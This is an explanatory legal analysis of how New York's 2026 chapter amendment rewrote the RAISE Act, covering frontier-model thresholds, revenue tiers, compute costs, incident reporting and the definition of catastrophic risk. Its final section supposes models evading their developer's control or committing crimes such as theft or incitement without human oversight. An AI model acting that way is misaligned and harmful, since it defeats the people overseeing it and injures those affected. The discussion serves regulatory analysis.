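# How the chapter amendments changed New York's RAISE Act

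## The June 2025 bill, the December 2025 deal and the March 2026 amendment

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that regulates the companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the resulting amendment. In the amendment, lawmakers removed a ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, and replaced a test based on training costs with one based on company revenue. They also created a state office to run the law and postponed its start to 1 January 2027. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Much of the new wording comes from a California law, SB 53.

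The term "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A statute needs a test that companies can apply to themselves, and lawmakers in New York and California both chose the amount of computation used in training. The amended New York law defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task.

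An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips working together would need about 116 days. The figure measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Under the amended law, the count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adjust an existing model.

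When a governor of New York signs a bill, it becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. A chapter amendment is a follow-up bill that changes the new law on terms the governor and the legislature agreed on before the signing. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the changes can be technical or can weaken a bill significantly. The governor signs the original text in exchange for these changes, and legislative leaders then introduce the follow-up bill. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe the practice as Hochul's alternative to a veto. The original wording is the law until the follow-up bill passes.

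SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the law does not ban the release of dangerous models. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation.

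### Three texts and an agreement

"The RAISE Act" may mean any of three texts, or the agreement that Hochul and the legislature reached in between.

The June 2025 bill, numbered S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly, passed both houses on 12 June 2025. The "B" marks its second revision. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) gives the official text. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, led the effort. PRIA's *New York S 6953*, an entry in an online bill tracker, gives the Senate vote as 58 to 1 and shows that the bill did not reach Hochul until 9 December. She signed it ten days later as chapter 699 of the laws of 2025.

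The Redline, which never had legal force, is the replacement text that Hochul proposed on 9 December. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that it was nearly verbatim California's SB 53 and that the governor at first treated it as her best offer. Legislators refused it, and further talks produced a compromise that was still based on SB 53 but departed from it on several points, including the reporting deadline.

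The December agreement was that compromise, and Hochul recorded it in her approval memo, the statement she issued with her signature. The memo did not alter the bill, so she signed the June 2025 text on 19 December. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the statute "as literally enacted" still used training costs to decide which companies it covered. Several news reports from that week describe the agreed terms as though Hochul had already signed them.

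The chapter amendment, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, rewrote the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the amended law, which companies will have to follow from 1 January 2027.

### What Hochul's memo promised

Hochul said the bill needed changes because it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." Under what she called clarifications, developers would publish AI frameworks with standardized criteria and report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred.

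The complaint about specificity has some basis. The June 2025 bill required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" but defined neither "appropriate" nor "unreasonable". The amended law lists ten matters that a company's framework must cover, from the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities to the security of unreleased models. Still, "clarifications" understates the changes. The amendments also deleted the release ban, cut the penalties and moved the start date, none of which Hochul mentioned in the passage setting out the agreement.

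She also made a promise, which few summaries mention, about frontier models modified by unaffiliated third parties. If the original developer files an incident report about such a model, the report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" of the incident. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes the promise in full. A company that lets outsiders download and alter its model may know little about what the altered copy did.

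S8828 contains no such sentence. Its list of what the reporting form must include covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model, but it does not mention modified models. Two related provisions allow a developer that learns more after filing to submit an amended report, and a large frontier developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. The second cannot be the promised clause, because the June 2025 bill already contained an almost identical one.

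The omission probably does developers little harm. The amended law does not stop a company from writing in its report that it does not know what a third party did to its model, and the new office could provide for such statements in its rules. But the statute does not expressly give developers the right to make them.

### How the legislature made the change

Bores introduced the chapter amendment in the Assembly on 6 January 2026, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version two days later. According to PRIA's *New York S 8828*, the Senate passed it on 28 January by 58 to 1, the same margin as in June. The Assembly substituted the Senate's bill for its own on 25 February and passed it on 11 March. Hochul received it on 20 March and signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) gives the same dates and chapter number.

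Section 2 of S8828 repeals article 44-B of the general business law, which held the entire RAISE Act, and adds a new article 44-B in its place. The June 2025 version had six sections, numbered 1420 to 1425, and the new one has ten, numbered 1420 to 1429. Some rules are unchanged, including the clause limiting the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which was kept word for word.

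Citations to the June 2025 bill can mislead readers because the amendment kept the article's number and name but changed what its sections cover. Section 1422 originally covered penalties but now covers reporting, and penalties are in section 1427. Subdivision 2 of section 1421 used to ban the release of dangerous models and now requires companies to review their frameworks once a year.

S8828 also opens with ten legislative findings, which the June 2025 bill lacked. One of them lists wildfire forecasting and prevention among the benefits AI could bring to New Yorkers, which seems more typical of a California bill than a New York one.

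Two parts of the 2025 chapter, the short title and the clause setting the start date, were outside article 44-B, so the repeal did not affect them. The start date clause needed its own amendment.

### The start date and an eight-day gap

Under the June 2025 bill, the law would take effect "on the ninetieth day after it shall have become a law." Counting from 19 December 2025, that day was 19 March 2026. In December, Berman and Oberfield told readers to expect an enforceable law by spring. In late January, Palfreyman (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, still referred to a 2026 effective date. Both were consistent with the text Hochul had signed.

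The RAISE Act's original effective date, the ninetieth day after it became law, was 19 March 2026. Hochul received the amendment, S8828, the next day and signed it on 27 March. Section 3 replaces the ninetieth-day clause with "January 1, 2027", and under section 5 that change took effect immediately. Neither section contains language making the change retroactive to 19 March. The findings, the repeal and replacement of article 44-B, and a severability clause (which preserves the rest of the act if a court strikes down one part) take effect "on the same date and in the same manner" as the 2025 chapter.

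The following timeline is inferred from those clauses and dates. On the face of the texts, the June 2025 bill was in force from 19 March to 26 March 2026, including its release ban and its penalties of up to $30 million. The new start date displaced it on 27 March. The most natural reading is that the old article has been dormant since then, and that its repeal and the new article will take effect together on 1 January 2027.

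Practitioners treat 1 January 2027 as the start date. Cooley gives it without qualification, as does Davis Wright Tremaine's later alert, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A stricter reader could object that a law already in effect cannot take effect a second time. But if the 2025 chapter's effective date remained 19 March, the link in section 5 would make the new article operative as soon as Hochul signed it, which would defeat the obvious purpose of section 3.

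The gap probably matters little in practice. Only the attorney general could have sued under the June 2025 bill, and a case would have rested on conduct during eight days, under rules the legislature had already voted to replace. But S8828 has no clause excusing violations from that period, so its wording leaves open whether the attorney general could sue over them.

### Errors in published summaries

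Neither the June 2025 bill nor the amended law includes annual independent audits, protection for whistleblowers or a start date in July 2027, though some published summaries list one or more of these as part of the RAISE Act.

Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law-firm article, includes the audits, the whistleblower remedies and the July date. It cites the bill as A6453-A, the print before the one the legislature passed, which may explain the audits and the remedies, though the article cautions that the chapter amendments might remove the audits. The July date appears in neither version. DWT's first alert lists an annual independent audit alongside the $1 million and $3 million penalties, but the audit requirement was dropped before the June vote, and lawmakers agreed to those penalties only in December.

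Cooley's comparison describes the amended law carefully but makes a related mistake about the earlier version. It presents the audit requirement and a section on employee protection as parts of the "original" act that the 2026 amendment removed, but neither is in the text that Hochul signed. This makes the governor's rewrite look like a larger retreat than it was. Cooley also describes a covered company as one spending more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million overall. In the June 2025 bill, the $5 million figure applied only to models made by distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

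An earlier version of the bill included the missing provisions. When Bores introduced it, he wrote that AI companies needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described the employee protections in May 2025, while the bill was still in the legislature. MultiState reports that an earlier amendment removed both the audits and the employee protections. Bores explained that his office believed existing New York labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

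*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, makes a smaller mistake in listing the computing-power threshold among the chapter amendment's additions. The June 2025 bill already used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The amendment removed the cost test that accompanied it and added the revenue test.

### The main changes

| Subject | June 2025 bill | Amended law |
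|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost, or a costly distilled copy | Foundation model trained with over 10^26 operations |
| Companies covered | Large developers: over $100 million spent on training frontier models | All frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm threshold | Critical harm: 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
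| Dangerous models | No release if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework, for large frontier developers |
| Public report on each new model | None | Transparency report at or before release |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
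| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Company registration | None | Disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs, for large frontier developers |
| Rulemaking power | None | New office may adopt rules |
| Start | Ninetieth day after signing | 1 January 2027 |

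## Who the law covers: from training cost to company revenue

The June 2025 bill imposed duties only on companies that had spent enough on training. The amended law covers companies based on how much computation they use, and how heavy their duties are depends on their corporate group's revenue. At late-2026 prices, the amended law covers few companies that the June 2025 bill would not have. The change mostly lightens the duties of well-funded labs that have little revenue.

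### The cost test in the June 2025 bill

The June 2025 bill placed all its duties on large developers. To be one, a company had to have trained at least one frontier model and to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. In the New York State Senate's text of the bill, a model could qualify as a frontier model in either of two ways:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a "compute cost" above $100 million.
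- Its developer made it by "knowledge distillation" from a model of that kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

Compute cost covered only the final training run, so a developer could leave out experiments, abandoned runs, salaries and data. The developer made its own assessment, which had to be reasonable, and priced the run at "the average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training started. A company that owned its chips also had to use those prices, even if its internal costs were lower.

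The bill was unclear about how to treat later rounds of training. A developer might have used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is above 10^26, but the developer could have argued that only one of the two stages was the "final training run" and counted only that stage's cost.

### The two tiers in the amended law

Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended law's definition of a frontier model has no dollar figure. It keeps the 10^26 threshold, and because the count includes later rounds of training, the developer in the example above would exceed it.

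The new definition is narrower in one respect. The June 2025 bill covered any AI model of the required size and cost, while the amended law covers only foundation models, which must be general-purpose. For example, a very large model trained only on biological data could have been a frontier model under the bill but might not be one now.

The amended law also covers companies earlier. Under the original law, a large developer had to have "trained" a frontier model, so a company partway through its first big run had no duties. The amended law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or "initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used or intends to use enough computing to pass the threshold. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts the run.

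The wording leaves a gap for incidents during training. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained", in the past tense, with more than 10^26 operations, and developers must report incidents involving their "frontier models". If something goes wrong when a run has reached 5 × 10^25 operations, the company is already a frontier developer, but its half-trained model may not yet be a frontier model. The new state office could settle the point in its rules.

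The wording about computing a person "has used, or intends to use" also helps companies that adapt other people's models. A firm might start with a published model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tune it with a thousandth of that computing. The resulting model is over the threshold, but the firm has not used that much computing, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer. DWT advises that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on others' models are outside the definition. However, the National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act* (2026), recommends that companies closely assess fine-tuning and material modifications.

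The second tier, large frontier developers, consists of frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a common owner with it. The law does not limit the figure to revenue from AI products or sales in New York, so a bank or retailer that trained a frontier model would count all its revenue. A minority investor's revenue does not count unless the investor controls the developer.

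| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model at or before release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
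| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs | No | Yes |

The basic facts in the first row are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The law's main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

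Short accounts often leave out the lower tier. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic must register with the state. It describes the law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which omits both the computing threshold and the smaller developers. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act: What Frontier Model Developers Need To Know*, written before the amendment's text was available, combined the revenue test with the $100 million compute cost and the distillation clause, a combination that appears in neither version of the law.

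### What 10^26 operations cost

How much the change matters depends partly on the price of a 10^26 run. The H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies rent, has a rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that each one does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The calculation is then:

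10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

The run costs about $139 million at $2 an hour, about $69 million at $1, and $100 million at $1.44. Above $1.44 an hour, any H100 run that exceeded 10^26 operations would also have met the June 2025 bill's cost test.

Published H100 rental prices in October 2026 were all above $1.44 an hour. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a guide updated that month, lists rates from $1.49 an hour at Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented chips, to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of completed rentals at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reported that Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, would raise its H100 rate from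 $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

| H100 price, October 2026 | Per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate in IntuitionLabs' guide | $1.49 | $103 million |
| Completed rentals, EconoTimes | $2.74 | $190 million |
| Median advertised rate, EconoTimes | $3.53 | $245 million |
| Nebius list price, Asianet Newsable | $4.50 | $313 million |
| Highest rate in IntuitionLabs' guide | $6.98 | $485 million |

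Because the June 2025 bill specified published prices, the $3.53 median is probably the closest match to its test. At that rate, the 10^26 threshold would have decided which H100 runs produced a frontier model, and the cost condition would have made no difference.

Newer chips do not change the estimate much. If Nvidia's B300 does 10^15 useful operations per second in training, two and a half times the H100 figure, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 28 million chip-hours. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, the B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, so the run would cost about $200 million. A year earlier the price was $4.55, and the same run would have cost about $126 million.

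Numerical precision matters more, and neither version of the law specifies the precision at which a developer should count operations. Chips do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that managed to train at 8 bits could halve its cost per operation. Its 10^26-operation run would then cost about $123 million on H100s at the median advertised price.

The cost test would have become narrower if prices had fallen far enough. Because the bill fixed the threshold at $100 million and did not index it, cheaper computing would have let developers do more training before reaching it. For H100s, with the price in dollars per chip-hour, the number of operations that $100 million buys is:

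operations = 1.44 × 10^26 ÷ price

At $1 an hour, a developer could have used up to 1.44 × 10^26 operations without producing a frontier model. At 50 cents, the limit would have been about 2.9 × 10^26. As the price fell, the bill would have stopped covering the smallest models above 10^26 first, and eventually only the biggest spenders would have been covered.

That was a reasonable worry when the legislature was considering the bill. AI CERTs, a certification company, reported that one H100 price index fell from $3.06 an hour to an average of $2.36 in June 2025. Prices then rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* relayed data showing that rental prices had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100 and 160 percent for the H200, a later chip of the same generation. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the rise in H100 rental prices at 40 percent when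 it launched an index of one-year contracts. Falling prices would narrow the law's coverage, but they had not begun to do so when the amendment removed the cost condition. The median advertised price would have to fall by about 59 percent before that condition excluded any H100 run above 10^26 operations.

Under the amended law, by contrast, cheaper computing would let more companies afford 10^26 operations and become frontier developers. The revenue threshold would keep the smaller ones out of the upper tier, but the lower tier would grow unless lawmakers raised the computing threshold.

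### Three companies under both tests

People who object to the revenue test usually have in mind a lab that, for example, spends $150 million on one training run and has $20 million in revenue. But at $3.53 per H100-hour, $150 million buys only about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is too few for a frontier model, so neither version of the law covers the lab.

If the lab paid $2.16 an hour or less when it started training, or used more efficient chips, the same budget could buy more than 10^26 operations. The June 2025 bill would then have made it a large developer, which had to write a safety and security protocol and obey the release ban. Under the amended law it is a frontier developer in the lower tier. It has to publish basic facts about its model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to publish a safety plan or the results of any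 risk assessment.

Conversely, the amendments extend the law to some high-revenue companies with inexpensive training runs. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of $60 million. The June 2025 bill would not have covered the company, because the model cost too little to be a frontier model. Even training ten such models for $600 million would not have made it a large developer, since only spending on frontier models counted. Under the amended law, the company is a large frontier developer and has every duty in the table.

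This case could arise only in the future, because a cost of $60 million implies an H100 price of about 86 cents an hour, well below any market price in October 2026. A developer that owned its chips would not have reached that figure either, since the bill used cloud prices to calculate cost.

Neither version of the law would cover a company with $30 million in revenue that spends $6 million distilling a model from another company's frontier model. The June 2025 bill would have classified the distilled model as a frontier model, but the company would have had no duties because it had not spent the $100 million required to be a large developer. The amended law would not cover the company because the distilled model falls far short of 10^26 operations.

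### Did dropping distillation let China off the hook?

The charge dates from December 2025, when Lapowsky reported on the Redline in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. The Redline left out the distillation clause, as the amended law does. Lapowsky explained that the clause was meant to keep New York's rules applying to companies like DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly trained its models by distillation. One of her unnamed sources said of the governor's proposal, "They just let China off the hook."

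As with the small company in the last example, the $5 million figure decided whether a distilled model was a frontier model, but not whether its developer had any duties. A company that made only $6 million distilled models would have needed 17 of them to pass the $100 million threshold for those duties. If DeepSeek's models were as cheap as the argument assumes, the clause would not have covered DeepSeek for a long time, if ever.

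The clause would also have been hard to apply. Someone would have had to show that the developer used a larger model or its output, that the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities", and that the larger model passed both the computing and the cost thresholds. Evidence for the first point would probably be in China, and the company that trained the larger model would hold the evidence for the third.

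The deletion had two effects. First, it excluded some developers that the June 2025 bill would have covered, such as one that spent $105 million on distillation without using 10^26 operations. Such a developer could exist, because $105 million buys only about 4.3 × 10^25 operations on H100s at the median advertised price.

The change also affects companies that are already large. Under the June 2025 bill, an American lab that distilled its flagship model into a smaller version for $10 million would have had to follow the rules for the smaller version too, including the ban on dangerous releases. Under the amended law, the smaller version is not a frontier model unless its own training passes 10^26 operations. The computing used to train the flagship does not seem to count, because the law adds up the original training run and later modifications of a "preceding foundation model", and distillation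 normally trains a separate model. A large frontier developer can therefore release a distilled model without publishing a transparency report on it, even if the model can do nearly everything the flagship can. This loss seems to me more important than the one involving China.

A better version of the argument about China concerns revenue. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a reprint of the City & State report, noted that a computing-cost test would have covered companies in countries such as China, where AI developers generally have lower revenue. Under that test, a Chinese lab with a $200 million training run and $50 million in sales would have been a large developer. It now has only the basic duties, assuming that its model operates in New York. But under the affiliate rule, a big technology group such as Alibaba or Tencent would be in the upper tier if it trained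 a frontier model that operated in New York, because the whole group's revenue counts.

### Revenue as a stand-in for risk

The best argument for the revenue test is that it is easier to apply. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to review the law's thresholds each year, with a preference for tests that are simple, that companies can apply before they begin training, and that outsiders can verify. Companies already calculate their gross revenue, and listed companies publish it. Under the June 2025 bill, a developer would have had to average cloud prices that varied more than fourfold for the same chip.

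When S&P Global Energy, a price-reporting business, launched daily assessments of chip rental prices in late 2026, it said the cost of comparable computing was hard to evaluate because prices vary with the chip, the provider, the type of service and the contract. Such assessments would have made the old training-cost test easier to apply, but the legislature had already abandoned it.

The advantage of using revenue is limited because many AI labs are private companies that do not have to publish it. Both versions of the law also depend on the threshold of 10^26 training operations, and usually only the developer knows how many operations a model took. A company that wanted to avoid the amended law would do better to dispute the number of operations than its revenue.

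Supporters also argue that the revenue test spares start-ups. The findings in SB 53 call for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is reasonable, but the June 2025 bill did not cover those smaller companies either. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act: New Compliance Requirements For Frontier AI Developers* concluded that start-ups were likely outside both the original test and the planned one. This is true of ordinary start-ups, which train nothing close to 10^26 operations, but not of the few that raise enormous sums to train frontier models. The two tests treat those few differently, though a company that can pay more than $100 million for computing can also afford to have a safety plan written.

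The third argument is that New York and California now have a common standard. The Mondaq article on what developers need to know describes the aim as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the two laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds. A company can therefore determine its tier in both states with one calculation.

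The Paypers pointed out that the two states' duties still differ. The shared thresholds may not last either. California's department must review its law's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect. New York requires no such review, although its office may recommend changes to the law in the annual reports it must produce from 2028. If California changes its thresholds, New York's legislature will have to amend its law to match them.

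However, revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer has few customers. Lapowsky pointed out that the June 2025 bill's main provisions would have applied to developers that had built powerful models but weren't yet earning much from them. Route Fifty made a similar point about labs that raise millions or billions in venture capital but have little or no revenue.

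The timing makes this worse, because sales normally come after release and the law uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A lab that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until January 2028. Growth that fast is plausible in this industry. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion. Anthropic was already far above $500 million, but a younger company growing at the same pace could become a major supplier before it had to publish a safety plan.

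Compute cost is also only an indirect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability for less money, so a fixed dollar threshold misses increasingly capable models. The threshold of 10^26 operations has the same weakness. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models that are developed by smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

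At current prices, the $100 million condition excluded almost no company above the 10^26 threshold, so the main disagreement is whether every company above that threshold should have the full set of duties. The June 2025 bill would have imposed them on nearly all such companies, while the amended law imposes them only on those with high revenue. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, the June 2025 approach is better, because the companies it would have added are few and well funded. Lawmakers could also have put a developer in the upper tier if it had either high revenue or high training costs. That would have covered both the lab with $20 million in sales and the rich company with a $60 million training run.

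### Universities, Empire AI and models that change hands

The June 2025 bill exempted accredited colleges and universities anywhere, to the extent that they engaged in academic research. The amended law limits this exemption to institutions in New York State and to research on AI models. A Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model for research and made it available in New York would now be a frontier developer. This problem is mostly theoretical while a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million or more, but the change is odd for a law meant to harmonize with other states' laws. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no explicit academic exemption.

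The amended law adds an exemption for Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides shared computing to New York research institutions, and for its associated institute. Universities are exempt only to the extent that they do academic research, but Empire AI's exemption has no such condition. The exemption does not mention users of Empire AI's computers, so a company that trained a frontier model on them would probably still be a frontier developer.

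The amendment also removed a rule about selling models. Under the June 2025 bill, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the buyer became the large developer and took on the duties, even if it had never trained a model. The Mondaq article for frontier developers says that universities would lose their exemption if they transferred rights to a commercial company, but the bill's text does not contain that condition. A company that bought a frontier model from a university would have become responsible for it, and the university would have kept its exemption.

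The amended law has no replacement for this rule. It mentions transfers only to require a new disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a company that has never trained one but buys a finished model outright is not covered, however high its revenue. The seller remains a frontier developer, but it no longer controls the model.

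The law has a gap when a buyer acquires a model without the company that trained it, as might happen if a failed lab sold its assets. The buyer could release the model in New York without publishing a transparency report, and would have no duty under the law to report an incident involving it. If the buyer acquires the whole company, the developer still exists as a subsidiary, and the buyer's revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold.

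## The harms the law is meant to prevent, before and after

The June 2025 bill called the disasters it aimed to prevent "critical harm". The amended law replaces that term with "catastrophic risk", and most of a developer's duties depend on the new term. The new definition covers smaller disasters than the old one and adds models that escape control. However, it leaves out most crimes, losses that build up over separate incidents, and falls in share prices.

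The table compares the New York State Senate's text of the June 2025 bill with the definition in the state's published code, from the Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026).

| Element | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dead or seriously injured | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Financial loss | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, ignoring lost share value |
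| Number of incidents | No limit | One |
| Developer's part | Its use, storage or release of the model caused or materially enabled the harm | Its development, storage, use or deployment of the model will materially contribute to the harm |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance from the model in creating or releasing one |
| Crimes by the model | Any penal-law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
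| Loss of control | Not a separate route | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Harm inflicted by a person | Counts only under three conditions | No special rule |

The new definition matches the one in AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, except for how numbers are written. Morrison Foerster also treats the two definitions as the same.

A disaster must both reach one of the thresholds and happen through one of the listed routes. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, an article by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group, lists the routes as alternatives to the thresholds. On that reading, any unsupervised cyberattack would be a catastrophic risk, even if it did only $500 of damage.

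### How much harm

The amendment roughly halved the casualty threshold, to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) gives the threshold as "50+", which is slightly off because exactly 50 casualties are not enough. Neither version defines "serious injury". The amended law's 24-hour reporting rule refers to "serious physical injury", but its definition of catastrophic risk omits "physical", so someone could argue that severe psychiatric injury counts.

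Readers of the December 2025 summaries may have missed this change. DWT listed definitions of harm among the remaining differences between New York and California. Mondaq's article on what developers need to know claimed to reflect the agreed amendments but still gave the 100-person test.

The financial threshold barely changed, from "at least" to "more than" $1 billion, but the kinds of loss that count changed more. The amended law's "property" includes intangible property, so stolen bank balances and destroyed data should count under both versions. Lost income is less clearly covered. If a cyberattack shuts a factory for a week, the owner loses sales but may not lose any property. The old phrase "rights in money" might have covered some of those losses, such as payments due under a contract, and the new wording probably covers fewer of them.

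Section 1423 of the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes any loss in the value of equity (ownership shares in companies). This makes sense because a company worth $1 trillion loses $1 billion in market value when its share price falls by 0.1 percent, so the loss from one bad headline could otherwise pass the threshold. The exclusion does not mention bonds or cryptocurrencies.

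### Weapons, crimes and loss of control

The June 2025 bill set no standard for the quality of a model's help with weapons. Translating manuals and drafting purchase orders for a group building a chemical weapon might have counted if that work "materially enabled" the resulting deaths. The amended law requires "expert-level assistance", which Gluck calls "a relatively high standard".

The amended law does not define the phrase, which has at least two plausible meanings. It could mean advice as good as a specialist's, or help that lets a beginner do what normally takes a specialist. A model that corrects a beginner's laboratory mistakes might fit the second meaning even if it provides no information beyond what a graduate student knows.

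The new list of crimes is much shorter. It omits arson, kidnapping and manslaughter, among many others that the old definition covered. The old definition also covered soliciting or aiding a crime. A model that, without instruction, persuaded people to attack others could have met the old definition but does not meet the new one.

Adding "cyberattack" probably restores much of the coverage lost by shortening the list, because a model does most of its direct damage through computers. But the amended law does not define that word either, so it is unclear whether a model commits a cyberattack if it uses a valid password to send a destructive command.

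Both lists fit New York's criminal law poorly. The state's penal law grades guilt as intentional, knowing, reckless or criminally negligent, so the old bill's "gross negligence" matched none of its terms. The new list takes its terms from California, whereas New York's penal law calls theft larceny and treats extortion as one form of it. The amended law does not specify which state's definitions of these crimes apply.

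In both versions, the crime route applies only to a model acting largely on its own. The old test was "no meaningful human intervention", and the new one is no meaningful "oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a model robs a bank while an employee watches its activity log and does nothing. This meets the old test because no one intervened. Under the new test, the developer could argue that the employee was overseeing the model. The attorney general would reply that oversight isn't meaningful if it lets a bank robbery continue, and that seems the better reading.

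As a result, neither version covers a hacker who directs a model step by step through a billion-dollar theft, unless the model also escapes someone's control. Deliberate misuse of a model counts mainly when it involves a weapon of mass destruction.

Loss of control is the largest addition. In the June 2025 bill, evading control was only one of the things a developer's testing procedure had to examine. Now it is a separate way for a harm to be covered, even if the model's conduct does not resemble a crime. Murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind, and neither version explains how to judge a model's. The amended law can cover loss of control without answering that question.

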